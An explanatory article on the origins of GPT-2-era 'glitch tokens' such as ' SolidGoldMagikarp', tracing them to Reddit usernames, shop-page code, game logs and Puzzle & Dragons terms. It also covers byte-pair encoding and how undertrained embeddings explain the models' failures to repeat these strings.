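# "SolidGoldMagikarp III: Glitch token archaeology": where GPT's anomalous tokens came from

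## What glitch tokens are and how the list was compiled

"SolidGoldMagikarp III: Glitch token archaeology" is a post that Matthew Watkins and Jessica Rumbelow published on 14 February 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a large AI safety readership. It covers about 140 strings of text, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which OpenAI's language models often failed to repeat when asked. Rumbelow and Watkins had reported the effect on 5 February in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) and published a technical follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), the next day. In the third post, they investigate how these strings came to be in the vocabulary that the models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J share. They state at the outset that they are not asking why the strings make models glitch.

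They had mostly called the strings "weird tokens" until "glitch tokens", a name from online discussion, stuck. Raemon and CronoDAS (2023), in *Glitch Tokens*, LessWrong's index page on the subject, define them by their effect, as tokens that cause anomalous output. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, define them by a presumed cause, as tokens that are in the vocabulary but nearly or entirely absent from the model's training data. It helps to use "glitch token" for a token that causes anomalous output and "undertrained token" for one that rarely or never appeared in the training data.

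### Tokens, embeddings and byte-pair encoding

A program called the tokenizer cuts text into units called tokens, taken from a fixed vocabulary, and gives the language model each token's number instead of its letters. In an example from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), GPT-2's tokenizer cuts "Tokenization" into two tokens, numbers 30,642 and 1,634, while " at", with the space in front, is a single token, number 379. The model uses each number to look up a row in a table. This row, the token's embedding, is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model and 4,096 in GPT-J. The row does not spell out the token. Its values start out random, and the model learns what the token stands for mainly from the passages in which it occurs.

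Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, most often by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single characters or bytes, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. It began as a compression algorithm, which Gage described in 1994, and Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to machine translation in 2016, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026).

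Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* illustrates this with a text that consists of "hug" ten times, "pug" five times, "pun" twelve times, "bun" four times and "hugs" five times. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. If merging continues until every word is a single token, the merges are as follows.

| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences of the pair | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
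| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug |
| 4 | p + un | 12 | pun |
| 5 | p + ug | 5 | pug |
| 6 | hug + s | 5 | hugs |
| 7 | b + un | 4 | bun |

The vocabulary now has fourteen entries. Two of them, "ug" and "un", were needed to build longer tokens but no longer appear in the tokenized text, because later merges absorb every "ug" into "hug", "pug" or "hugs" and every "un" into "pun" or "bun". BPE never removes such fragment tokens from the vocabulary, even though they would not appear in the training data of a model trained on this text.

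Such leftovers are common on the glitch token list. Rumbelow and Watkins found fourteen families in which one odd token contains another. For example, three successive merges produced "oreAndOnline" (token 40,240), "InstoreAndOnline" (40,241) and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" (40,242), each adding a piece to the one before. Merging also explains truncated entries such as "ertodd", a fragment of " petertodd".

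The toy example also shows that a string only has to occur often enough to become a token. BPE merges are based on total occurrences, so a name that appears ten thousand times on one web page counts as much as a word that appears once on each of ten thousand pages.

### GPT-2's vocabulary and WebText

The vocabulary dates from GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They ran BPE on bytes because starting with every Unicode character would have taken up more than 130,000 entries before the first merge, whereas the 256 byte values can encode any string. They also stopped BPE from merging across types of character, after noticing that it wasted entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They made an exception for spaces, so many GPT-2 tokens begin with one.

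The vocabulary's 50,257 tokens consist of 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one special token that marks the end of a text, according to Hugging Face. The bytes are numbered 0 to 255 and the merges follow in order, so a token's number shows when it entered the vocabulary. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43,453, so it was roughly the 43,200th of the 50,000 merges. It was frequent enough to be included, but ranked well behind most of the vocabulary.

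A leading space can determine whether a string becomes a glitch token. Commenters on the second post noticed that ChatGPT could repeat "rawdownload" when the word appeared in a sentence without quotation marks, but failed when it was inside them. A reply explained that the tokenizer splits " rawdownload", with a space before it, into two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download". When a quotation mark comes directly before the word, there is no leading space, so the tokenizer uses the single token 30,905, which is on the list.

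*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) notes that OpenAI reused the GPT-2 tokenizer for GPT-3. GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, has the same 50,257 tokens. According to its model card, *GPT-J 6B*, the embedding table has 50,400 rows, but the tokenizer doesn't use the extra ones. Oddities that entered the vocabulary from the web in or before 2019 therefore carried over into models trained on other text.

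GPT-2 learned from WebText, a collection that OpenAI built but did not release. It contains the text of web pages that Reddit users linked to, rather than Reddit discussions. To find pages that people thought worth sharing, Radford and colleagues took every outbound Reddit link that had received at least 3 karma, the site's measure of users' approval, and extracted the text from the resulting 45 million links. The version they used excludes links created after December 2017. After they removed duplicates, cleaned the text and took out all of Wikipedia, slightly more than 8 million documents remained, totaling 40 gigabytes.

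Radford and colleagues describe the tokenizer but do not say which text supplied the counts for its merges. No one can rerun the process because, as Karpathy and Turgutlu point out, OpenAI never released the code that trained the tokenizer. *Data Mixture Inference* uses the merges to estimate the make-up of the text, which it puts at 99.1% English for GPT-2. That fits WebText, which OpenAI had filtered for English, but it would also fit many other scrapes of the English-language web. If the counts did come from WebText or something close to it, the strings on the list had to be common online by the end of 2017.

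### From odd clusters to a list of 141

Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens by accident in January 2023, while developing a way to generate prompts that push a model towards a chosen output. They were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers. Their technique depends on tokens with related meanings having similar embeddings. To check this, they grouped the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into clusters and gives each cluster a centre. Most clusters made sense. But when they looked up the token nearest to each centre, expecting a typical member, they kept finding the same few strings, including control characters, " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens rarely belonged to the cluster whose centre they were closest to.

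Many of these tokens had embeddings close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, not closest to zero as Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed. In the largest GPT-2, they tended to lie unusually far from the average. Rumbelow and Watkins searched the web for the strings and found nothing of substance, so they asked ChatGPT about them, but its answers made no sense.

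At least one of the strings was already a curiosity among people who worked closely with these models. In *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a social media thread from 2 February, one participant names " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a favourite and invites others to try to get GPT-3 to repeat it. Another reports that ChatGPT and the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 reliably answered "distribute", while the older text-davinci-002 answered "disperse", which helped to show which models descended from which. Rumbelow and Watkins added a search of the entire vocabulary.

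To find glitch tokens, the researchers tested all 50,257 tokens on davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. They chose it over ChatGPT, which had no adjustable settings and changed from day to day. They set the temperature to 0, which should make a model give the same answer every time, and put each token into a request of the form "Please can you repeat back the string … to me?" They then compared the answers with the originals by pattern matching, ignoring capitals and quotation marks. A few thousand tokens failed. The researchers gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked it to repeat each list as accurately as possible, which left 374 suspected glitch tokens.

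The researchers then divided the 374 tokens by judgement. They called 241 "merely confused". Most of these are fragments of ordinary words and seldom appear on their own. For example, ChatGPT gave "website" when asked for "bsite" and "sovereignty" when asked for "ignty". The researchers called the other 133 or so "truly weird", because ChatGPT stalled or substituted something unrelated, or because davinci-instruct-beta produced something insulting, sinister or bizarre.

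The researchers acknowledged that the boundary between glitch tokens and merely confused ones was soft. Their list of 133 grew to 141 as they found more tokens, and the third post uses a "somewhat imperfect list of 140". Two of the entries, " Leilan" and "aterasu", are also among the 241 tokens that were supposed to be merely confused. Another 24 of the 141 are control characters with numbers below 256. They belong to the starting set of bytes, so no merge produced them and there is no website or game to trace them to. The list is a good sample of the strangest cases but not a complete one, because any token that davinci-instruct-beta happened to repeat correctly in the first round would have been dropped.

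### What the models did with them

ChatGPT's plainest failure was to replace one string with another. Over many attempts, it repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as " reception". More often, it stopped after the opening quotation mark. With some of the longer strings, it stopped when it reached the first glitch token.

The completions from davinci-instruct-beta were more varied. Some were evasive ("I can't hear you"). Asked to repeat "StreamerBot", the model produced "You're a jerk", and for " guiActiveUn" it gave "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, even though at temperature 0 there should have been only one answer. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations were almost equally likely, so tiny rounding errors in the computation decided between them. They could not explain why about 15% of the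 many thousands of completions they collected contained " newcom", a piece of "newcomer" that the models easily repeated when asked.

The posts show a selection of the most striking completions from twelve wordings of the request. In the second post, Rumbelow and Watkins ran a less selective test of GPT-2 and GPT-J on 85 of the tokens. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompt showed three examples of a string followed by its copy, then gave a fourth string for the model to copy.

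| Model | Glitch tokens repeated (of 85) | English words repeated (of 100) | Nonsense strings repeated (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

The last column shows that the models do not fail on these strings merely because the strings are meaningless. Random letters and digits are no more meaningful than "EStreamFrame", but the tokenizer breaks them into short tokens that are common in the training data. The results also show that the problem was not limited to ChatGPT or to models with OpenAI's instruction tuning.

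All of these observations come from models available in early 2023. On 14 February, the day the third post appeared, Rumbelow and Watkins added a notice to the first post saying that ChatGPT seemed to have been patched overnight. The GPT-3 models in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models directly, still glitched, and the researchers continued their experiments there.

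## Where the strings came from

Watkins and Rumbelow traced most of the strings to usernames, the code behind shop pages, the logs and files of computer games, and one Japanese mobile game. They used web searches, image searches and questions to ChatGPT, and readers of the posts supplied several of the best identifications. The evidence is strongest where several listed strings appear together on one page, or where someone who knew the source came forward. Merely finding a string somewhere in a search is the weakest evidence, because a string had to be very common in the text used to build the vocabulary to become a token.

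### Usernames from Reddit and Bitcoin

Six of the tokens come from the usernames of people who posted on r/counting, a section of Reddit where members count upwards together, one number per comment. They are " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " RandomRedditorWithNo", " Smartstocks", " Adinida" and " davidjl". A reader of the first post found the names together in a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Another worked out that the code belonged to a bot that updates the community's "Hall of Counters", a leaderboard of its most active members. The token " davidjl" lacks the last three characters of the username davidjl123 because GPT-2's tokenizer does not merge letters with digits. The programmer Willison notes in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that this user topped an r/counting table with 163,477 posts.

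Six names from one small community are very unlikely to be a coincidence. ChatGPT's mistakes are also consistent with a counting community, since it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and, for a time, " Smartstocks" as "406". It is less clear which pages made the names so frequent. Watkins and Rumbelow credit the Hall of Counters, but a leaderboard lists each name only once, so it could be the source only if the text contained many copies of it. The comment threads are at least as likely a source, because Reddit shows the author's name above every comment and these members had each posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments.

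The origin of " TPPStreamerBot" is among the best established, because the bot's creator came forward in the comments. Twitch Plays Pokémon was a livestream whose viewers played a Pokémon game together by typing commands into a chat. Fans kept a running feed of events on Reddit, and the bot copied the streamer's chat messages into it. The creator also recalls once typing an unrelated username into Talk to Transformer, a website that ran GPT-2, and getting back text in the format of the bot's updates. If that memory is right, GPT-2's training text included some of those updates. The Redditor SolidGoldMagikarp belonged to the same community, so that name may have entered the vocabulary by more than one route.

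Two more usernames belong to Bitcoin developers. Watkins and Rumbelow attributed " petertodd" to the developer Peter Todd after also considering a Canadian academic administrator who has a Wikipedia page. Todd uses "petertodd" as a single word on GitHub, on Reddit and in his website's address, and GPT-3 often wrote about Bitcoin when they gave it the token. In the comments on Rumbelow and Watkins's second post, Watkins listed " gmaxwell" as unexplained, then found a GitHub account of that name. Its owner, Greg Maxwell, confirmed the match and suspected that abusive Reddit comments about him and Todd had contributed. Both identities are well established, but nobody has shown which pages repeated the two names often enough to make them tokens.

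### Shop pages and game files

Watkins and Rumbelow found "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" in the source code of a shop page that seems to describe an ivory or champagne-coloured dress. The same code accounts for "quickShip", "isSpecialOrderable", "channelAvailability", "inventoryQuantity", "wcsstore" and "catentry". A broken page on another website exposed similar code containing "soType" and "soDeliveryDate". One reader linked the strings to David's Bridal, an American wedding-dress retailer. So many odd strings occur together that the type of source is well established, but the particular shop is less certain. Shop software can write the same field names into every product page, so one large catalogue could make them very common.

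Watkins and Rumbelow attribute ten tokens to Kerbal Space Program, a game about building and flying rockets. They found "srfN", "istg" and "sqor" in a saved game that someone had uploaded to GitHub to demonstrate a bug. A reader recognised " guiIcon" and " externalToEVAOnly" as properties that the game's mods (add-ons made by players) give to objects.

Other games left similar traces:

- **Minecraft:** Its logs contain "ForgeModLoader", "MpServer" and "UCHIJ". Forge is a framework for Minecraft mods, and a reader linked another token, "FactoryReloaded", to a Forge mod called MineFactory Reloaded.
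- **Rocket League:** "PsyNetMessage" appears in the logs of this car-football game, as part of the label for each numbered message that the game sends.
- **Space Engineers:** "SpaceEngineers" appears in the logs of this building game.

These attributions are fairly firm. The strings are too peculiar to have many sources, and logs repeat the same labels. Players also post these logs online when they ask for help.

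For strings that stand alone, Watkins and Rumbelow often had only a match to go on.

| String | Proposed source | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| largeDownload | "View large" and "Download slide" run together on academic journals' pages | Good: the error is widespread |
| DevOnline | Logs of Steam, a service that distributes games | Fair: it appears in the logs |
| Downloadha | An Iranian download site | Fair: the name is distinctive |
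| iHUD | A mod for the game *Skyrim* | Fair: the name matches, but its frequency is unknown |
| EngineDebug | A cheat for the game *Extreme Paintbrawl 4* | Weak: chosen because other tokens came from games |
| ItemTracker | A service for managing laboratory samples | Weak: the researchers were not convinced themselves |
| ÛÛ | Pictures made from text characters | Weak: it rests on web searches and one example |
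| cffffcc | Two YouTube playlists with similar names | Very weak: a playlist title is not a frequent string |

### Puzzle & Dragons

The largest surprise was a group of tokens from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game in which players collect monsters. Watkins and Rumbelow found the connection through " Leilan", the name of a fiery goddess in the game. GPT-3 wrote elaborate stories about her. " Mechdragon" and " Skydragon" are series of dragons, and "TAMADRA" is a rare monster. "aterasu" and "uyomi" are the ends of the names Amaterasu and Tsukuyomi, Japanese sun and moon deities who appear as characters in the game.

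The Japanese token "龍喚士" means "dragon caller" and occurs often on the game's Japanese website. On the American site, "Dragon Caller" repeatedly appears near "Dragonbound", which is also on the list. Watkins and Rumbelow matched "Dragonbound" to a third token, "龍契士", using ChatGPT's translation. That link would be weak alone, but the other names support it. Tracing "aterasu" and "uyomi" to the game also depends on the rest of the group, because the deities' names occur in many other places.

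Readers corrected some of the details. Watkins and Rumbelow thought that Leilan had no basis in traditional mythology, but a player explained that she represents the red bird in a set of characters based on four mythological Chinese constellations. The researchers first linked "裏覚醒", which contains the word for "awakening", to anime in general. They moved it and "ゼウス" ("Zeus") into the Puzzle & Dragons group after learning that the game has an upgraded character called Awoken Zeus. They removed "DragonMagazine", which shares its name with a long-running magazine about role-playing games and has no known link to Puzzle & Dragons.

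The vocabulary includes "サーティワン", Japanese for "thirty-one", and two shorter tokens inside it. The blogger Greg Roberts had connected the word with Baskin-Robbins, the ice cream chain known for its 31 flavours, but this did not explain why the vocabulary included its name and not those of bigger advertisers. On 26 February 2023, a reader called DKPL pointed out that Baskin-Robbins had sponsored a dungeon in the Japanese version of Puzzle & Dragons almost a decade earlier, and that the names of seven things in it began with "サーティワン". This links the word to a game already identified as the source of other tokens, but does not show how often the names appeared online.

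English-language fan sites may explain why Japanese game terms appear in a vocabulary built almost entirely from English text. A player recalled two large ones, PuzzleDragonX and PADForum, which have since disappeared. If such sites printed Japanese names beside the English ones, their pages could have passed a filter for English while repeating the Japanese names many times.

### The search for "ーン"

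The search for the origin of "ーン" shows how the method could go wrong. The token is two characters from katakana, the Japanese script used mainly for foreign words. The first lengthens the vowel before it, and the second is the consonant "n". ChatGPT answered that "ーン" was not a valid word, so Watkins and Rumbelow tried Google Images, which returned pictures of a lavender-haired cartoon girl.

In "SolidGoldMagikarp III", a reverse image search led to *Uma Musume: Pretty Derby*, a franchise in which famous racehorses are reborn as girls. Further searching identified the girl in the image as Mejiro McQueen, whose name in katakana, メジロマックイーン, ends in "ーン". The paper notes that many Japanese words must have the same ending, but the image results seemed to point only to her. Asking GPT-3 whether "ーン" might be the sound of a horse then produced a yes. The paper considers fan fiction as a possible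 source but leaves the question open.

The dates make this origin very unlikely. WebText excludes links created after December 2017, and OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. *Uma Musume* was announced in 2016, but the anime did not begin until April 2018, and the mobile game that made the franchise a bestseller came out in February 2021, two years too late. The anime could have contributed only if OpenAI built the vocabulary from text newer than WebText. Google's results reflected what was popular in 2023, not what was common online when OpenAI built the vocabulary. "ーン" is also such an ordinary ending that it could have come from any large collection of Japanese names, perhaps the Puzzle & Dragons pages.

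When a reader searched for "PsyNetMessage", Google returned an academic paper and copies of GPT-2's vocabulary, while Bing and DuckDuckGo returned Reddit threads with Rocket League crash logs. No search engine could find fan sites that had gone offline.

ChatGPT was an even less reliable guide, because the researchers asked it about strings it could not process properly. When they showed it the code for the dress, it seems to have treated the code as a possible malicious script. Before linking "裏覚醒" to anime, they usefully checked their image searches by trying random combinations of Japanese characters, which did not mostly produce anime pictures.

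### Counting the strings in OpenWebText

In September 2024, the LessWrong user Lao Mein tried a more direct method in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, searching for the listed tokens in OpenWebText, a public recreation of WebText. Its text comes from roughly the right period and, unlike a web search, shows how often each token occurs. Lao Mein also gave tokens to GPT-2 and used its continuations as clues to where they had appeared in its training data.

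The method explained " practition", whose origin Watkins and Rumbelow had expected to remain a mystery. Lao Mein found it only 13 times as a separate token, compared with 9,942 times for " practitioner" and 14,646 for " practitioners". Most of the 13 were misspellings such as "practitioneers", forms of "practitioning", or words broken across lines. " practition" is therefore a fragment token with no special source.

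Watkins and Rumbelow noticed that the tokens made of repeated "ÃÂ" come in lengths that double, as they would if BPE kept joining two copies of the same string. They concluded that the original text must have contained a great many of these strings. Lao Mein found 9,468 instances of a 64-character version, all on pages from the Internet Archive, an online library. On one page, the pattern continued for 200,000 characters. Such strings typically appear when software repeatedly misreads a text's encoding. A few pages damaged in this way can add several tokens to a vocabulary.

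Lao Mein traced "EStreamFrame" to function names in a Python library, after one reader had guessed that it came from a shop selling bicycle frames.

" SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "InstoreAndOnline" do not occur as tokens in OpenWebText, and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" occurs once. Strings that rare could not have been among the 50,000 merges, so either the original WebText contained pages that the recreation lacks, or OpenAI built the vocabulary from different text. To trace these strings, Lao Mein had to rely on GPT-2's continuations and the order of the vocabulary.

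The continuations were weak evidence. After " TheNitromeFan", GPT-2 generated text about the history of "this subreddit", which suggests Reddit but not r/counting in particular. Lao Mein could not get the model to start counting.

### Neighbouring token numbers

Token numbers are another clue, because BPE creates tokens in order of frequency. If "oreAndOnline" occurs only inside "InstoreAndOnline", then once BPE has created "oreAndOnline", the pair "Inst" and "oreAndOnline" is as frequent as the pair BPE just merged, so BPE is likely to merge it next. This is why the last three members of the "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" family have consecutive numbers. "oreAnd" comes 21 places before "oreAndOnline" because it also occurs in programming terms such as "IgnoreAndReturn".

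The same reasoning explains the gap between "GoldMagikarp" (42,202) and " SolidGoldMagikarp" (43,453). Reddit often writes a username with "u/" in front. "u/SolidGoldMagikarp" has no space before "Solid", so it adds to the count for "GoldMagikarp" but not to the count for the full token, which starts with a space. This difference in frequency is enough to explain why the full token came later. Lao Mein suggested that it came later because the tokenizer processed more of this user's posts later, but BPE counts pairs across the whole text before each merge.

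Strings that never overlap can also have neighbouring numbers if they come from the same page template. Watkins and Rumbelow had attributed "natureconservancy" to the Nature Conservancy of Canada, which uses that word as its web address, while its American counterpart uses just "nature". They could not find "assetsadobe" anywhere and wondered whether it came from an attempt to steal design files from Adobe. Lao Mein noticed that "natureconservancy" is number 41,380 and "assetsadobe" follows within three places. In OpenWebText, "assetsadobe" was almost always part of an image address from the American Nature Conservancy's website.

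Later copies of The Nature Conservancy's pages contain both strings in their image addresses. In *Get the Magazine*, images come from a server whose name begins "natureconservancy-h.assetsadobe". The same name appears in a copy of the organisation's home page recorded in November 2020 by OONI, a project that monitors internet censorship. Every image address on that server contains each string exactly once, so a large collection of such pages would give them almost equal counts. The strings are separate tokens because a hyphen and a dot come between them. "natureconservancy" may have become a token slightly earlier because it also appears elsewhere, including in the Canadian organisation's address.

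Close token numbers alone don't show that two strings came from the same source. Leaving out the 24 control characters, the tokens on the list form about 6,800 pairs. If their numbers were scattered at random across the 50,000 merges, about one pair would fall within three places of each other. The shared server name makes the Nature Conservancy case convincing. Lao Mein also pointed out that the r/counting names have neighbours such as "411", " 412", " Racial" and "Mario", and took this as a sign of text from Reddit. That argument is much weaker, since unrelated strings can easily be equally common.

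On 21 September 2024, the day after this analysis, Lao Mein published a longer catalogue, *Glitch Token Catalog - (Almost) a Full Clear*. The first post had failed to trace two tokens: "?????-", which occurs three times in OpenWebText, and "?????-?????-", which does not occur there. Watkins and Rumbelow also could not trace the longer one with a search engine. When Lao Mein gave GPT-2 the shorter string, it continued with a legal definition, snatches of dialogue or rows of hyphens, which did not point to any one source.

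## Why the tokens got too little training

In their first post, Rumbelow and Watkins offered a "possible, partial explanation" for the glitches. They wrote that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from text scraped off the web but trained its models on a more carefully selected collection. If the vocabulary text included shop pages, game logs and Reddit threads that the training text lacked, the models would have tokens for strings that rarely appeared in training.

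Some mismatch between the vocabulary and the training text is certain for GPT-J and, to a large extent, for GPT-3, because they use a vocabulary made for GPT-2 but were trained mostly on other text. A mismatch can explain GPT-2's undertrained tokens only if OpenAI built the vocabulary from something other than WebText.

### Maxwell's guess and Gwern's reply

The Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on language models, argued over this point in the comments. Maxwell found it odd that the list contained both his username and Peter Todd's, since the two men knew each other and had worked together. He reasoned that if abusive Reddit comments about them had helped to create the tokens, someone at OpenAI might then have noticed an early model defaming the two men and filtered out the material, or a general clean-up might have removed it.

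Gwern thought this very unlikely. OpenAI had assembled GPT-2's data haphazardly for what was then a minor research project, and the GPT-2 paper mentions no such filtering. ChatGPT could also describe both men's careers. Maxwell then suggested that Reddit or OpenAI had removed the comments as repetitive spam, regardless of whom they named. Gwern found that more plausible, but objected that it still required an earlier dataset for the tokenizer and a later, cleaner one for the model. The GPT-2 paper describes only one dataset, and Gwern had always assumed that the tokenizer was built from it, which is the natural choice because a tokenizer should compress the text the model will learn from. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* says "No one really knows" and leaves the dispute unresolved.

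ChatGPT's knowledge of the two men is weaker evidence than Gwern took it to be. The tokenizer doesn't use the token " gmaxwell" for "Gregory Maxwell", so a model could learn a lot about the man without learning anything about the token for his username. But GPT-3 had learned something about that token too, so no filter can have removed every occurrence of it. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's second post asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with each glitch token. It gave "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin" for " gmaxwell", but "Disperse", "Allocate" and "Circulate" for " SolidGoldMagikarp".

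### Fragments of longer tokens

Fragment tokens can be undertrained even when the vocabulary and the model are built from the same text. " TheNitrome" (42,089) and " TheNitromeFan" (42,090) have consecutive numbers, which suggests that the shorter string almost never appeared outside the longer one in the vocabulary text. A model trained on that text would hardly ever receive the shorter token.

Fragments of ordinary words sometimes reach the model through misspellings. In *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, Lao Mein notes that the tokenizer splits " practitionerr" into " practition" and "err", rather than " practitioner" and "r". The tokenizer applies merges in the order BPE learned them, and it learned "err" (8,056) long before " practitioner" (32,110).

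The frequency below which a fragment glitches is uncertain. *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, a short online exchange, suggests as a rule of thumb, based on a handful of tokens, that some fragments begin to glitch below about 15 occurrences. The fragments " practition" and "ortunately" glitched below that level, while Lao Mein found that the more frequent " volunte" did not glitch.

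"GoldMagikarp" may be almost entirely a fragment too, despite the gap of 1,251 places between it and " SolidGoldMagikarp". Usernames written without a leading space may have caused the gap. In large texts, an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The two token numbers differ by 3%, so about 3 occurrences in every 100 without the space would be enough.

### What happens to an embedding without training

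A language model needs one table of numbers for reading tokens and another for writing them. The input table contains the embeddings. To choose the next token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*, and multiplies it by each token's row in the output table, *u*. The result is a score for each token, which the model converts into a probability, *p*. In its simplest form, each training step then changes the token's output row as follows:

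change in *u* = *η* (*y* − *p*) *h*

Here *η* is a small step size, and *y* is 1 if the token came next and 0 if not. For a token that never comes next, *y* is always 0, so every step subtracts a little of *h*. All such tokens move in much the same direction, and their scores become very low.

In the input table, by contrast, training adjusts a token's row only when the token occurs in the text. If a token never occurs, its row keeps its random starting values, unless the developers apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at each step and so moves the row towards zero.

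Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, pointed out in a comment on the first post that GPT-2's embeddings are "tied", meaning that it uses a single table for both jobs. When an untrained token appears in a prompt, GPT-2 therefore reads a row that training has shaped only to stop the model from writing that token. GPT-J has separate, "untied" tables. Nanda believed that GPT-3 did too, on the word of someone who had worked on it, and warned that patterns in GPT-2's embeddings might not carry over.

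This explains both parts of the failure to repeat a string. The input row contains little information about which string the user typed, and the output row makes the right answer extremely unlikely. This explanation does not cover why a model wrote "distribute" or an insult instead.

### Why distance from the centre is a poor sign

Rumbelow and Watkins's measurements show how much the position of the glitch tokens relative to the centre (the average of all the embeddings) varies between models.

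| Model | Average distance from the centre | Distance of the clearest group of glitch tokens | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.39 | about 1.53 | Nearest |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.84 | about 3.33 | Farthest |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | about 0.06 | Nearest |

The geometry explains how the strings were first noticed. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles. Two typical GPT-J tokens, each 1.00 from the centre, are therefore about 1.42 apart, but a token at the centre is only 1.00 from either of them. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that the anomalous tokens seemed closer to everything than other tokens were. A commenter identified this as hubness, the tendency of a few points in such spaces to be near neighbours of very many others.

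Even within one model, glitch tokens can't be identified by their distance from the centre. In GPT-2 small, "quickShip", " externalToEVA" and " TheNitrome" are among the tokens nearest to the centre, while "inventoryQuantity", "isSpecialOrderable", "soDeliveryDate" and "natureconservancy" are among the farthest.

The three tokens near the centre are all fragments of longer tokens, while the four far from it are complete strings. "quickShip" and "inventoryQuantity" come from the same shop code. If OpenAI had left those shop pages out of GPT-2's training text, neither token would have been trained, and both should lie in the same place. The simplest reading is that GPT-2 did train on such pages, where "inventoryQuantity" occurred in full but "quickShip" nearly always occurred as part of "quickShipAvailable". The recognisable strings among GPT-2 XL's farthest tokens are also fragments: "rawdownload",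 "reportprint", "embedreportprint", " RandomRedditor" and " TheNitrome".

The tokens nearest to GPT-J's centre also include complete strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " Adinida" and "PsyNetMessage". GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 possible byte values, but UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, never uses 13 of them. The tokens for ten of those 13 bytes are among the 19 that Rumbelow and Watkins list as nearest to GPT-J's centre. Valid text cannot have trained these ten tokens, so the complete strings listed with them probably received almost no training either.

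Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the tokens nearest the centre had moved least from their starting values. Rumbelow and Watkins rejected this because glitch tokens appear at all distances, "advertisement" is about as close to the centre as some of them, and GPT-2 XL reverses the pattern. The unused bytes suggest that Armstrong was right about GPT-J. GPT-2 is a poor test of the idea because it uses the same table for input and output embeddings, so training keeps moving the rows of tokens that never occur.

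The distances also count against Maxwell's guess. If a filter had removed the text containing " gmaxwell" and " petertodd" before GPT-2's training, both tokens should lie among the untrained ones. But in GPT-2 small, " gmaxwell" is 3.26 from the centre, close to the average, and " petertodd" is also at an ordinary distance. In GPT-J, " petertodd" is the 74th closest token to the centre, which is consistent with GPT-J having trained on different text.

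### Land and Bartolo's test

Land and Bartolo turned the theory of untrained embeddings into a method that works across models. For models with tied embeddings, they start with tokens that are certain to be unused, such as placeholders, and average their output rows to get a reference, *r*. They then compare the direction of every other row, *u*, with that reference:

distance = 1 − (*u* · *r*) / (|*u*| |*r*|)

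A value near 0 means the token's row points in the same direction as the unused tokens' rows, so the token is probably undertrained. For models with untied embeddings, the sign of undertraining is an unusually short input row, which can be found without reference tokens.

These measures only rank the candidates, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% in each model with three prompts that should make the model write the token. One shows a device repeating the same input many times, another asks what the string means, and the third repeats the string in an unbroken row. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

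In OLMo v1.7, an open model whose developers supplied the number of times each token had occurred in training, the measures tracked these counts closely across ten orders of magnitude. Running the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as undertrained, and testing only the top 2% by these measures found 175 of them.

The results for models with related vocabularies allow a direct test of the mismatch explanation. The Pile is a public text collection from EleutherAI.

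| Model | Source of the vocabulary | Training text | Confirmed, of those tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 | WebText | 49 of 999 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | WebText | 67 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | Microsoft's own collection | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | The Pile | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | The Pile | The Pile | 10 of 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | The Pile | The Pile | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | The Pile | A different collection | 178 of 993 |

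GPT-J and OLMo, which each combine a vocabulary and training text from different sources, have many more confirmed undertrained tokens than GPT-NeoX. GPT-J was trained on the same text as GPT-NeoX but with a borrowed vocabulary, and it has twenty times as many of these tokens. OLMo reuses GPT-NeoX's vocabulary with different training text, and it has 178. All three models have untied embeddings, so tying cannot explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because many of OLMo's undertrained tokens are combinations of punctuation marks rather than names or code.

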